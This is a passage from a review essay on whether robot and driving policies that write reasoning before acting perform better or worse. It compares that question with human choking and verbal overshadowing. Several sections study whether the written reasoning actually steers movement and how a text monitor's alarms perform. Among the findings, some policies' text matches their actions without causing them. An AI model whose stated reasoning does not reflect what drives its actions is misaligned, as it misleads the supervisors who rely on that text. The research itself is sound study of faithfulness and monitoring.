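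Letting the action expert read the newest entry in the ledger made almost no difference. The robot succeeded 73.3% of the time when the text was visible and 74.3% when it was hidden. This is the clearest case in which a robot needs to write, but it doesn't need to write before it acts, because the hidden version writes while the arm is moving.

### Other signs of harm

One result in *TacitVLA* looks like evidence that writing disrupts robots. The researchers trained the three versions on RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated memory tasks in four groups. On the Reference tasks, No Reasoning succeeded 35.2% of the time, the version with visible text 27.7%, and the version with hidden text 37.8%.

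But writing can't have caused the drop directly, because none of the policies wrote anything on these tasks. Only the four counting tasks came with reasoning text in training. If the drop is real, it must be a side effect of training. An action expert that learned to rely on text in the counting tasks might have learned less from the images. The drop could also be due to chance in training or testing, since the group has only 200 test cases. Over all 16 tasks, the version with visible text and No Reasoning scored nearly the same, at 45.8% and 46.5%.

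Gao and colleagues argue that text is a poor way for robots to reason, and cite this to explain why they gave OpenVLA visual information instead. They think irrelevant or vague words interfere with choosing a movement, and that too much visual information can do the same.

The idea is plausible, but their design doesn't test it for text. A test would need two policies that differ only in how much irrelevant text they produce. Their results on visual information don't strongly support the idea either. They started with six kinds of visual information and dropped two, depth and the outlines of image regions, because these were rarely useful and took time to compute. Their policy picks a few of the remaining four at each step, and by their own account it performs nearly as well as a version that always uses all four. If extra information interfered much with movement, the version that uses all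 four should do worse than the one that picks.

Chen's meaningless tokens are better evidence that useless output can hurt, because they lowered success in every version of the test. But those tokens couldn't help the policy, while real reasoning text usually mixes useful facts with useless ones. The experiments so far don't show how much irrelevant material a text can contain before it does more harm than good.

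### What success rates leave out

Standard LIBERO is the closest equivalent in these studies to a skill that a golfer has practised for years, so if writing disrupts well-learned movements in robots, the effect should show there. In *TacitVLA*, the version that wrote and read its text had eight fewer successes in 2,000 attempts than No Reasoning, a difference of 0.4 percentage points that is well within chance. But the test can detect only disruption severe enough to make the robot fail.

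Driving allows a finer measurement. For 1,434 recorded stretches of real driving, the researchers had each version propose six paths for the next 6.4 seconds, then calculated how far the best of the six was from the path the car actually took. The average distance was 1.17 metres for No Reasoning, 1.14 for visible text and 1.12 for hidden text, so text made the planned movement slightly more accurate. This distance measures the planned movement itself, much as Beilock measured the distance between ball and target.

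Other driving measures are less clear. The simulated car caused collisions in 5.5% of runs with visible text, 6.7% with hidden text and 6.9% with No Reasoning. It drove about 1.0 kilometre per collision or departure from the road with visible text, compared with 0.87 for both of the others. These differences favour visible text but are small enough to be chance. All three versions are too slow for the simulated car's schedule, so the simulator evidently waits for them, as LIBERO does. The scores therefore don't include any harm from reacting late.

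A success rate also doesn't measure how long each success takes. On LIBERO-Plus, the policy with visible text succeeds more often than No Reasoning, but its arm would need almost twice as long to make the same movements if it stopped to compute. If every attempt took the same number of movements, No Reasoning would complete about 17 tasks and the policy with hidden text about 19 in the time the policy with visible text completed ten. Someone who pays for a robot by the hour might therefore prefer a policy that completes more tasks in that time, even if it fails more often.

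None of these figures measures how smoothly the arm moved. Writing may have made the movement rougher without making the robot fail. Correcting a flaw had a similar effect on the strokes of Toner and Moran's golfers.

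## Does the written reasoning steer the robot's movement?

*TacitVLA* compared separately trained policies, with their text either visible or hidden. The comparison shows that a policy can learn to manage without reading its text, but not whether the text affects the movements of a policy that does read it. Supervisors need to know whether it does, because text that doesn't affect a robot's movements isn't worth reading, however sensible it looks.

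Researchers can test whether a policy's written reasoning steers its movement by editing the text, holding everything else fixed and seeing whether the movement changes. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in self-driving cars, recommends such tests and notes that driving benchmarks usually omit them.

A movement can also change for reasons unrelated to meaning. Inserting text from outside might disturb the network, so Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, first re-inserted each policy's own text and confirmed that nothing changed. New wording might shift the movement a little even when the meaning stays the same. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, corrected for this by subtracting the effect of a paraphrase:

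effect of an edit = D(A′, A) − D(A″, A)

A is the path a car plans from its original text, A′ the path from the edited text, A″ the path from the paraphrase, and D the average distance between two paths.

Early evidence that text can steer a robot came from the 2024 trials in which operators corrected it with remarks. According to Trinh and colleagues, success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% with these remarks. Policies without written reasoning gained less from such remarks. But the operators often knew something the robot didn't, such as where the screwdriver was, so the gain depended on their knowledge as well as on the text.

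### Changing the objects in the text

Trinh and colleagues separated the effect of the written reasoning from that of the instruction in DeepThinkVLA, using the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal. The tasks all share one scene, so the robot can't tell from the camera image whether to turn on the stove or put the bowl on the plate, and has to get the goal from language.

Their edit replaces every object name with another name from a fixed list. For example, "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box", with "stove" replaced the same way throughout the passage. They edited the instruction, the reasoning text, or neither, and ran 600 attempts in each of four conditions.

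| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| correct | the policy's own | 97.3% |
| correct | the policy's own, with object names changed | 76.5% |
| object names changed | the policy's own, written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| object names changed | what the policy writes when the instruction is correct | 59.3% |

The robot received the same wrong instruction in the last two conditions, and only the text differed. Correct text raised success by 47.8 percentage points, and all ten tasks improved, by 10 to 87 points. The text therefore did more than repeat what the images already showed.

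But the text didn't fully make up for the wrong instruction. Success stayed 38.0 points below the level with a correct instruction and the policy's own text. Before the run, Trinh and colleagues had recorded a prediction that the shortfall would be only 5 to 15 points. Evidently, either the policy also uses the instruction directly or the conflict between the two texts interferes with its control. When the instruction was correct but the reasoning named the wrong objects, success fell by 20.8 points, but the robot still completed most attempts.

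The instruction may account for some of the 47.8 points. It had the wrong object names but kept its verb, and only one thing in the scene can be turned on. Correct text raised success by an average of 66 points in the four tasks that involve turning on, pushing or opening something, and by 36 in the six that only involve putting one thing somewhere. Perhaps the verb was enough to guide the robot in some attempts once the misleading text was gone. Ten tasks are too few to be sure, and testing a wrong instruction with no reasoning text would help to settle it.

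Trinh and colleagues also replayed five attempts at turning on the stove, with the reasoning text changed to name the wrong object. In three, the named object, such as a basket, wasn't in the scene, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the text named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for it. Five attempts prove little, but they suggest that naming the wrong object misleads the robot mainly when that object is present.

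### Correcting the mistakes that policies make themselves

A policy rarely confuses a stove with cream cheese in its own reasoning. *When Reasoning Helps Action* tests what happens when the mistakes a policy does make in its text are corrected. Its method, TRUST, adds a second network that uses the camera images and the unfinished text to estimate how likely the finished text is to be correct. When the estimate is low, TRUST considers the ten most likely next tokens and favours those that raise the estimate. The policy itself stays unchanged. An AI model, Claude Opus 5, judged whether the finished texts were correct.

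For the driving policy Alpamayo 1.5, TRUST raised the share of correct texts from 75.9% to 90.0%. In 888 simulated scenes, it reduced collisions only in the 300 hard ones, where the uncorrected car had strayed more than 30 metres from the path a human driver took. Collisions fell from 46 (15.33%) to 32 (10.67%) in those scenes. In the other 588, the published percentages imply a rise from 98 to 104.

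The scenes were chosen because the car did badly in them, so its next attempt might go better by luck. The researchers also tested another method on the same scenes, which writes four complete texts and uses the one with the best estimate. Collisions stayed at 15.33% with that method, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. However, that method also raised the share of correct texts to 85.9% without reducing collisions.

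The way TRUST changed the text may explain the difference. In the hard scenes, the number of statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total slowing that followed them nearly tripled. This is good evidence that the text affects the car's speed. Some of the safety gain may therefore come from text that is more cautious in general, rather than more accurate about the scene.

TRUST improved DeepThinkVLA's text as well. The share of correct claims about whether the gripper held something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct claims about what to do next rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. But the robot didn't benefit, succeeding in 78.86% of 1,509 attempts at LIBERO-Plus tasks with its own text and 78.26% with the corrected text. The corrections did change the outcomes of individual attempts, turning 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

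The researchers compared the text with how the robot's fingers moved. About 81% of the texts stated an intention to grasp or release something. In the action chunk that followed these texts, the fingers moved more than 2 mm in the stated direction only 9.0% of the time. They moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time and hardly moved in the remaining 76.1%.

This is a strict test, because a chunk lasts only half a second. A text may mention a grasp while the arm is still on its way to the object, or a release that should come only after the arm has carried the object across the table. The 9.0% therefore means that someone reading the text couldn't have predicted what the gripper was about to do, but not that the robot went against its text in nine cases out of ten.

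The researchers also replaced the text outright, using the same 100 attempts each time.

| Text given to DeepThinkVLA | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Corrected | 89% |
| Claims about holding an object reversed | 87% |
| Claims about which object is which changed | 87% |
| Claims about positions reversed | 88% |
| Next action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
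| None | 91% |

None of these differences from the original text is statistically reliable, since every 95% interval includes zero. The text still had some effect on the movement, because the gripper commands changed in 19% to 27% of the edited chunks. But gibberish changed the commands in 22% of chunks, about as often as the meaningful edits did, and no edit noticeably changed how close the arm came to its target.

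### Why two studies of the same policy seem to disagree

Changing object names lowered DeepThinkVLA's score by 20.8 points in one study but had no effect in the other. The most important difference is probably how much the robot needed language to identify its task. In an earlier run on all four LIBERO suites, Trinh and colleagues found that wrong names in the reasoning lowered scores by 19.3 points on Goal, 6.2 on Spatial, 4.7 on Long and 3.2 on Object. Most of the Long tasks, for example, are the only task in their scene, so a robot can identify them from the scene alone. Only 390 of the 1,509 attempts in *When Reasoning Helps Action* came from Goal, and the rest came from the other three suites.

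Sample size may also explain part of the difference between the results. Trinh's four losses average about 8 points, and a test with 100 attempts could easily miss a loss of that size. But sample size doesn't fully explain the difference. The interval for changed object claims runs from 5 points worse to 7 points better, which just excludes an 8-point loss, even if the attempts were spread evenly over the suites.

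The two studies also edited the text differently. Trinh and colleagues changed every object name. Six other corruptions they tried, including shuffling sentences, reversing directions and inserting random tokens, reduced performance less. TRUST mostly corrected claims about the gripper and the next action, because the policy already identified objects correctly 94.4% of the time. A false sentence about whether the robot is holding a pot may do little harm, because the robot can see the pot in its camera images, but those images don't show which of ten possible tasks somebody wants done.

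DeepThinkVLA reports a test that helps reconcile the results. Removing the text from a version that had learned only by imitation barely changed average success on the four standard suites, from 96.8% to 96.5%. Substituting random text lowered the average to 85.1% and success on Goal to 60.2%. So the policy can do well without text and still fail when it gets bad text. A robot that succeeds 91% of the time without text, as in the table above, could therefore still be vulnerable to a wrong object name.

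The version of the policy may also matter. *When Reasoning Helps Action* used one trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The second stage was meant to tie the movements more closely to the text, but most corrections still had no consistent effect. The best-supported conclusion is that DeepThinkVLA's text can determine which object the robot goes for when the images don't make the choice clear, but there is little sign that it controls how or when the gripper moves.

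### How much is an alarm about the text worth?

TRUST can also work as a monitor that raises an alarm when DeepThinkVLA's text is probably wrong. In the test, 42.8% of the texts were wrong. The monitor flagged 83.6% of the wrong texts, and it also flagged 13.4% of the correct ones. For 1,000 texts, this works out as follows:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong texts | 358 | 70 | 428 |
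| Correct texts | 77 | 495 | 572 |

Of the 435 alarms, 358 (about 82%) are correct. This percentage depends heavily on how often the policy makes mistakes. The researchers built their collection from scenes where the policy's texts for the same image contradicted each other, so its error rate in everyday use may be lower. If only 10% of texts were wrong and the monitor worked equally well, it would raise 84 correct alarms and 121 false ones, so only 41% would be correct.

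The 82% figure covers only the text, not how many failures the alarms could prevent. That also depends on how often wrong text leads to failure and whether correcting it changes the outcome. Acting on DeepThinkVLA's alarms led to nine more failures in 1,509 attempts, which is no real change. Alpamayo 1.5's alarms were less reliable, right about 73% of the time by the same calculation, but acting on them reduced collisions in hard scenes because the car's speed responded to the corrected text.

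### Text that matches the movement without causing it

Nguyen and colleagues compared two driving policies, Alpamayo 1.5 and the older ORION, in a simulator. They first checked how often each policy's text about speeding up, slowing down or keeping its speed matched what the car did. ORION's text matched at least 74% of the time in every situation they tested. Alpamayo 1.5's lowest match rate was 13%, when the car was approaching a stopped car.

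The researchers took a text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step on an empty road. On average, ORION then planned to travel 0.44 metres less over the next three seconds. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, at 0.43 metres. Replacing the whole text with the repeated word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. ORION's movement therefore depends on its text, but not on what the text means. Its text and actions probably agree because both depend on the same images.

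The meaning of the text affected how far Alpamayo 1.5 planned to drive. Over two seconds, text about a pedestrian on an empty road shortened the planned distance by 0.35 metres, text about a stopped car shortened it by 0.39 metres, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. These small changes added up, and after about six seconds of driving with the text about a stopped car, the simulated car was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. The low agreement between the text and the car's movement came largely from timing, since the car often slowed to a crawl early, while its text still called for slowing down.

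The text's influence also depends on what the car can see. Nguyen and colleagues put an obstacle in the simulated road and gave Alpamayo 1.5 text describing a clear road. When the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane, the false text had no effect and Alpamayo stopped as usual. When it was a pedestrian near the kerb, Alpamayo hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped when it used its own text. Language models that choose between actions seem to behave similarly. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that edited reasoning has less influence once a model strongly prefers one action.

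These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road. Alpamayo learned from recordings of real driving, so the simulator's images were unfamiliar and may have given it less useful information. Manalu and colleagues used recordings of real driving and found a smaller effect. Their strongest edit to the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's text moved its planned path by 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, while blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres. The edit had about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras, which is still noticeable because losing camera input is such a drastic change.

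The driving policy ORION changed its path no more when its stated decision was reversed than when it was paraphrased, which agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' findings. AutoVLA, another driving policy, responded more to having its text deleted than to any change in what the text meant.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the cars' planned paths matched the directions in their unedited text. When AutoVLA's text mentioned going left or right, the planned path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo 1.5, it did so in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. This test may be too crude for Alpamayo, which often writes about nudging to one side to get round an obstacle. On a road that bends to the right, a car can nudge left and still end up to the right of where it started.

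If the result holds up, though, a policy's text can be good for one purpose and bad for another. AutoVLA's text would be more useful for predicting which way the car will turn, while Alpamayo's would be more useful for making the car slow down by correcting the text.

Training probably affects how closely the movement follows the text. Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo R1, an earlier version. The newer version was trained with rewards meant to make its text and actions agree. But they say it also had a stronger vision-language model and more training data, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference.

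### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning, which reflects why the robot acted as it did, from functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance. Reasoning can have either property without the other. For instance, writing might help a policy detect a cyclist, even if the reason it then writes for braking has nothing to do with why it braked.

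The study compared Alpamayo's output on 200 driving scenes before and after it was trained with rewards. Its planned paths often improved even when its text was no better, or when a human annotator thought the older text fitted the scene better. More accurate driving is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning has become more accurate.

Foutter and colleagues then tried to train for faithfulness directly. Their policy writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and then plans a path. A second network, called Pinocchio, checks whether the description fits the images, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. Training rewards the policy for passing these checks and for planning an accurate path.

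In about 20,000 scenes from Germany, where the policy had not been trained, 61.4% of its outputs passed every check, compared with 43.4% for a policy rewarded mainly for accurate paths. The more consistent policy's paths were about 4% less accurate, a small difference that could still matter in traffic.

Written reasoning must pass every check to be faithful in their sense, but passing doesn't prove that it is. The text and the path can match even when the text's meaning has no influence on the path, as happened in ORION.

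The researchers also used an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. The new policy's path responded appropriately in 21 scenes and its text in 12, but both responded and matched each other in only five. Alpamayo 1.5 managed this in about three. The paper describes the difference as a 1.6-fold improvement, which is correct but amounts to two extra scenes. More importantly, the car often reacted to a hazard that its text did not adequately account for.

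### When the plan is right and the movement is wrong

A robot can also write a sensible plan and fail to carry it out. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a policy that wrote the correct plan every time on a set of familiar LIBERO tasks. Most of its failures came from its movements. On a harder task, it correctly planned to pick up a can of soup but then grasped the cream cheese beside it, an error that correcting the text would not fix.

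Their solution is to check the movement against the plan before the robot moves. The policy generates ten sequences of actions for the same plan, and a simulator predicts where each would lead. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares the results with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes. On tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways, choosing among ten sequences instead of using one raised the success rate by up to 15 percentage points. When the camera angle and background changed, the success rate was only 45%, but 17 points higher than the next-best method's.

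This makes the movement depend on the text even if the policy would otherwise have ignored it. It works only if the plan is right and at least one of the ten sequences would carry it out. The test also gave the method an unusual advantage, because the simulator that predicted the results was a copy of the one the robot was working in. A real robot would need its own model to predict the results of its movements, and errors in that model could lead it to approve the wrong sequence.

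## Do the causes of disruption in people have counterparts in robots?

DeepThinkVLA's text can send the robot's arm to the wrong object, but it has little visible effect on the gripper. Golfers who describe a putt, by contrast, still aim at the right hole but hit the ball less accurately. Psychologists have proposed several causes, each of which depends on something inside the person, such as a routine that can break into separate steps or a limited supply of attention. Writing could disrupt a robot for the same reason only if its software has something that works similarly.

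### Breaking a routine into steps

Two other theories closely resemble explicit monitoring, in which paying attention to a movement breaks up the routine. In all three, the harm comes from interference with the movement itself. In Masters's theory of reinvestment, people under pressure return to the rules they learned as beginners and try to steer the movement with them. In Wulf's constrained action hypothesis, thinking about the body leads people to control it deliberately, which interferes with faster automatic processes.

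The best evidence is still the footballers who got slower with one foot and faster with the other under the same instruction. *Choking Under Pressure* (DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues, 2011) reports that Gray's baseball batters made more errors and swung less consistently under pressure, but became better at judging whether the bat was moving up or down. So pressure seems to have drawn their attention to the swing, though it could have caused the errors in some other way.

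In a VLA policy, the closest counterpart to a fused routine is the action chunk. DeepThinkVLA computes all ten movements of a chunk at once, whether or not it writes any text first. The text is another input to that computation and can't make the policy start the third movement separately from the fourth.

Policies that produce movements one token at a time look more like a golfer working through a checklist. One of them, π0-FAST, got worse when Yin and colleagues trained it to write text before acting. But π0-FAST produces its movements piece by piece even when it writes nothing, so the text can't have broken them up. Other policies of this kind improved with text.

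A better test is whether text about the arm's movement does more harm than text about the goal, as it should if explicit monitoring applies to robots. In Lu's experiment, though, the text about movement seemed more useful, at least as measured by success rates.

A robot that stops between chunks moves in separate segments, somewhat like a beginner. But it stops because it is waiting for a computation, and any slow computation will make it stop, even in a policy that writes no reasoning.

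### Attention used up by something else

Distraction theories give nearly the opposite explanation. Under these theories, worries and other irrelevant thoughts take up working memory, so people fail at tasks that need it. A practised putt needs little working memory, so distraction should not affect it much, and experienced golfers did putt normally while listening for words.

DeCaro and colleagues wanted to find out when each kind of failure happens. Comparing a golfer with someone taking a maths exam wouldn't show this, because too much differs between them. They used two sorting tasks with the same pictures instead. Each picture was a coloured square with one or two symbols inside. In one task, a single feature decided the category, so that red symbols might belong in A and green ones in B. People find such a rule by testing guesses, which takes working memory. In the other task, three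 features counted. Each had a value of +1 or −1, and a picture belonged in A if

x + y + z > 0.

Psychologists think people learn this kind of category by gradually building associations, much as they learn a motor skill, and usually can't state the rule.

Offering people a reward for doing well harmed their learning of the simple rule. Having others monitor them harmed their learning of the three-feature category and their performance on a task of pressing keys in sequence. So people can fail under pressure in two ways, depending on the kind of pressure and the kind of task. One weakness is that the formula for the three-feature category amounts to "at least two out of three", which a persistent student could put into words.

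Transformers, the networks behind language models and most VLAs, have something that resembles limited attention. To produce a token, the network gives a weight to every token it has received or written so far, including those that represent the image, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose one relevant token scores s points higher than N others that all score the same. Its weight is then

e^s / (e^s + N).

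With s = 5 and 250 other tokens, the relevant token gets 37% of the weight. If the policy adds 350 tokens of reasoning, the relevant token's share falls to 20%. Training can compensate by raising the score, and a network computes many sets of weights, so this calculation shows only how crowding could happen. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes errors in the long reasoning of language models to limits on attention, although other researchers attribute them to the difficulty of the individual steps.

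Robots show some sign of crowding. In Chen's experiment, a policy that produced 200 meaningless tokens before each movement succeeded 2.2 points less often on the familiar tasks. The published averages imply a loss of about 4.5 points on the two harder versions. Similarly, a second task disrupts people more when the main task is less practised. But each robot figure comes from a single trained policy, and the difference between the two losses is small. Real text also takes up room, but it helped the same kind of network, so its useful content evidently outweighed any harm from crowding.

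The drivers who commented on the road presumably reacted late because talking divided their attention, whereas a robot reacts late because generating text takes computing time.

### Words that lose detail

Verbal overshadowing is explained differently, as the result of people perceiving more than they can say and then relying on what they said. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports the large replication with faces. In 31 laboratories, people who described a robber right after watching him on video identified him 4 percentage points less often than people who hadn't described him. When people waited 20 minutes before describing him, as in the original experiment, the difference was 16 points across 22 laboratories. The original experiments had found a difference of 22 to 25 points.

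A wait of 20 minutes made the harm four times as large. A temporary change in how people approach the test, like the analytic frame of mind that Lewis and Dawkins propose, could explain this more easily than a change to the memory itself. If the description simply replaced the memory with a poorer one, the wait shouldn't matter so much.

But words leave out a great deal. Xie and Alanwar compare language to a compressed file and cite a measurement that speech conveys about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. By one estimate, the senses take in about a billion bits per second, while all human behaviour amounts to only about ten. Critics say that estimate ignores the unconscious control of movement, which they think accounts for most of the information a person processes. If they are right, a golfer's description of a stroke leaves out nearly everything about how it works.

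A rough calculation shows the same gap in a robot. OpenVLA chooses each of the seven numbers in a movement from 256 levels (8 bits), so one movement can carry up to 56 bits and four movements up to 224. Zawalski's policy summarizes four time steps with one of 729 phrases, such as "move left", and log₂ 729 is about 9.5 bits. The phrase can hold only about 4% as much information as the commands. The true gap is smaller because successive movements resemble each other, but no one could reconstruct the arm's path from the phrase.

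If the text leaves out a detail, the policy can still get it from the image, whereas the witness in the face experiment can't look at the robber again.

In *More Than Picturing the Future*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what text leaves out by comparing how well a robot's movements could be predicted from the current scene plus different kinds of extra information. The score was 0.616 with a compressed form of written reasoning and 0.678 with images of what happened next. The comparison isn't fair, because images of the real future show where the arm went.

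Reasoning in images can also mislead a robot. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier policy, LaST₀, that predicts whole future images instead of writing. When only the background changed, LaST₀ recognized its task in 2% of cases, compared with 66% for their own policy. Their policy first represents the stages of a written plan and then concentrates on the object and its destination. Either change might account for the improvement, but reasoning in images clearly doesn't ensure that a robot keeps the right details.

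### Words that compete with the skill

Some psychologists explain verbal overshadowing as a competition between declarative and procedural memory. In their view, a golfer who has just rehearsed facts about putting relies on those facts when the practised routine would work better.

Learning to produce words and learning to move could interfere with each other, because a policy often uses the same weights for both. So far, training on text has mostly improved movements. In *TacitVLA*, though, the policy with visible text scored lower on one group of memory tasks for which it had no text, but that could be chance.

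Competition can also happen while the robot acts. Xie and Alanwar gave two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, an instruction for a different task from the one they had learned in that scene. The table shows how the policies responded, as a percentage of attempts. In LIBERO-Goal only the instruction identifies the task, while in LIBERO-Object the arrangement of the objects also identifies it.

| Policy and tasks | Completed the instructed task | Completed the scene's usual task |
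|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 97 | no usual task |
| π0.5, Goal | 97 | no usual task |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 0 to 1 | 97 to 100 |
| π0.5, Object | 28 | 30 |

On the Object tasks, OpenVLA-OFT behaved as usual despite the instruction. π0.5 completed neither task in the remaining 42% of attempts, although it had been trained on both. π0.5's failure is one of the clearest cases of language disrupting a robot's learned behaviour.

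The π0.5 result resembles the Stroop effect more than the golf experiments. In the Stroop effect, people take longer to name the colour of the ink when the word itself names a different colour. In the original experiment, they needed 110 seconds for 100 such words and 63 seconds for 100 plain squares. π0.5 likewise received words that didn't fit what it saw, whereas the golfers putted worse after giving descriptions that were, as far as anyone knows, accurate. π0.5 also received its words as an instruction and didn't write them, so the result shows that language can disrupt a policy but doesn't show that a policy's own writing disrupts it.

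### Two loops in a typist

Typing experiments provide unusually direct evidence that attention to the body disrupts a skill. In *The Left Hand Doesn't Know What the Right Hand Is Doing* (2009), Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump cued skilled typists to type either every letter of a word or only the letters that belong to one hand. The hand cues slowed the typists markedly and caused more errors, even when there were no letters to leave out. Typing didn't suffer when colours marked the same letters. The disruption evidently came from having to know which hand typed which letter, rather than from picking out letters.

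Logan and Crump explain this with two control loops. The outer loop chooses the words, and the inner loop turns each word into keystrokes. The outer loop has no access to which finger does what, so a typist can follow a hand cue only by watching the inner loop, which slows that loop down. Vanderbilt University (2013) describes a later study by Logan's group in which skilled typists couldn't say where many of the keys were. Novices didn't seem to learn the positions in the first place.

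In another experiment, described in National Geographic's *Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing*, Logan and Crump sometimes made the screen show something different from what typists had typed. When the typists said whether they had made a mistake, they tended to believe the screen, but their fingers still slowed down after real mistakes.

Robots with a separate planner or action expert have a similar division of labour. An instruction such as "Pick up the tennis ball" is roughly equivalent to a word sent to the inner loop, because it is in the form that the faster part normally receives. On this account, such instructions should not disrupt control, but making the planner spell out what each joint does should, because that is equivalent to a hand cue. No robot study seems to have compared the two kinds of text in this way.

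DeepThinkVLA behaves a little like the typists who believed the screen. Its text was often wrong about whether the gripper held something, yet correcting the text didn't help the robot. But the typists' fingers slowed after real errors, which is evidence of a second process that detects errors. Nobody has found such a process in DeepThinkVLA, and the results would be the same if the text had no effect on the gripper.

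The hidden-text version in *TacitVLA* deliberately separates the words from the part that controls movement. Words that never reach that part can't disturb it directly, although they can still take up time on a shared processor.

### Or thought and routine working together

Other psychologists and philosophers think real skills don't divide so neatly. Christensen and colleagues (2016) distinguish three levels of control. A tennis player might decide to come to the net more often (strategic control), choose to play a volley (situational control) and adjust the racket to meet the ball (implementation). On this view, the higher levels keep adjusting the lower ones throughout a match, and an expert who stopped thinking would play worse.

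Bebko and colleagues (2005) studied people learning to juggle three balls by bouncing them off the floor. As the juggling became automatic, people also got better at adapting it to different balls and to a sloping surface. They should have become less adaptable if control and automaticity were opposite ends of one scale. However, people can adapt a movement without consciously thinking about it, so the finding is weaker support for the role of thinking than it first appears.

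Robots that write before acting fit this view better than they fit explicit monitoring. The text usually specifies which object to reach for and what to do next, and the images supply the details of the reach. But engineers designed them to work that way, so the robots' success shows that this arrangement is possible but doesn't settle which theory is right about people.

### Language models on tasks where talking harms people

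A more direct way to look for shared causes is to give machines the tasks on which thinking aloud harms people. Ryan Liu and colleagues did this with language models and vision-language models in work first posted in 2024. They compared answers given directly with answers given after chain-of-thought, which means having the model reason step by step in writing first. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, a paper that Liu co-wrote, report that reasoning lowered scores on three kinds of task:

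- judging whether strings of letters fit a hidden grammar, after seeing examples
- recognizing a face among others that fit the same description
- learning to sort items by a rule that has exceptions

On other tasks the results were mixed, according to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), so models don't simply share every human weakness.

The face task is the most relevant to robots. Writing about the pictures made the model do worse, even though it still had them when it answered. A text description that loses detail can therefore do harm even when the image is available. A robot would have the same difficulty finding one particular mug among several that all matched its description.

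Reasoning can also lower models' scores on tasks where people have no such trouble. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked models whether strings of letters read the same forwards and backwards. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, was right 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it, which is about 53 more mistakes in 800 strings. People would surely do better by checking letter by letter. Reasoning made almost no difference to another model, Gemma4-31B, on the tasks it had nearly mastered. A third, DeepSeek-R1-32B, scored higher on several tasks in its reasoning mode, but its "non-thinking" mode didn't turn reasoning off, so the comparison can't show the effect of reasoning.

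In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) studied when models go wrong by cutting off each written chain of reasoning after every step and making the model answer from what it had written so far. Many models reached the right answer early but changed to a wrong one as they continued reasoning. The table gives three examples from tests with images, in percent correct.

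| Model and test | Answering at once | Full reasoning | Stopping at the first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL, VMCBench | 75.7 | 75.1 | 84.3 |
| VL-Rethinker, MMStar | 62.7 | 63.0 | 76.7 |
| R1-VL, MathVerse | 26.2 | 52.8 | 68.5 |

The last column overstates what a model could achieve in practice, because stopping at the right moment requires already knowing the answer, and every extra stopping point is another chance to guess correctly. Caldarella and colleagues point out that models lost correct answers more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), even though lucky guesses are rarer on open questions. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. Full reasoning still beat answering immediately on most tests, by a wide margin on MathVerse.

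It is hard to predict from human psychology which tasks reasoning will disrupt. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended reasoning helped models with questions about what people mean, but hurt on some trick questions and questions about simple physics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that long deliberation goes with failure on questions about other people's beliefs. Hard questions might cause both the long deliberation and the failure, but limiting the length of the reasoning also helped. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether Liu's result on hidden grammars extended to word associations. Reasoning affected social and non-social associations differently, which statistical learning alone doesn't explain.

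Models and people may handle the same difficulties differently. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 reasons at greater length about sentences that people find confusing than about simple comparison sentences. But the model commonly wrote about 1,000 tokens even on the simple ones, which people can understand without such long reasoning.

Liu's experiments make it plausible that thinking in words can worsen the performance of people and machines for similar reasons on some tasks. But the tasks all end in a single answer, and none involves controlling a movement.

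### Learning a skill with or without the words

Golfers who describe a putt add words to an existing routine, whereas a policy that writes before acting has usually had text throughout its robot training. Acting without text would be new to that policy. This difference in training may explain more than any of the mechanisms above.

The contrast isn't perfect. Golfers usually start with spoken rules, so their skill was never entirely wordless. Typing is probably a better example of a skill people learn without being able to explain it. Policies also don't learn words and movements entirely together, because the backbone learns language from the web before it is trained on robot recordings. Only the reasoning text is learned at the same time as the movements.

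Two experiments would help separate training history from the other causes. Researchers could take a policy trained only on movements and insert accurate text before each chunk, similar to what Flegal and Anderson did with their golfers. The policy would probably get worse, but perhaps only because it had never received such input, so they would also need to test it with irrelevant text of the same length. Researchers could also teach beginners to putt while describing every stroke from the first day, then test them with and without the description. If these golfers putted equally well either way, the harm to ordinary golfers would seem to come from being unused to describing their strokes.

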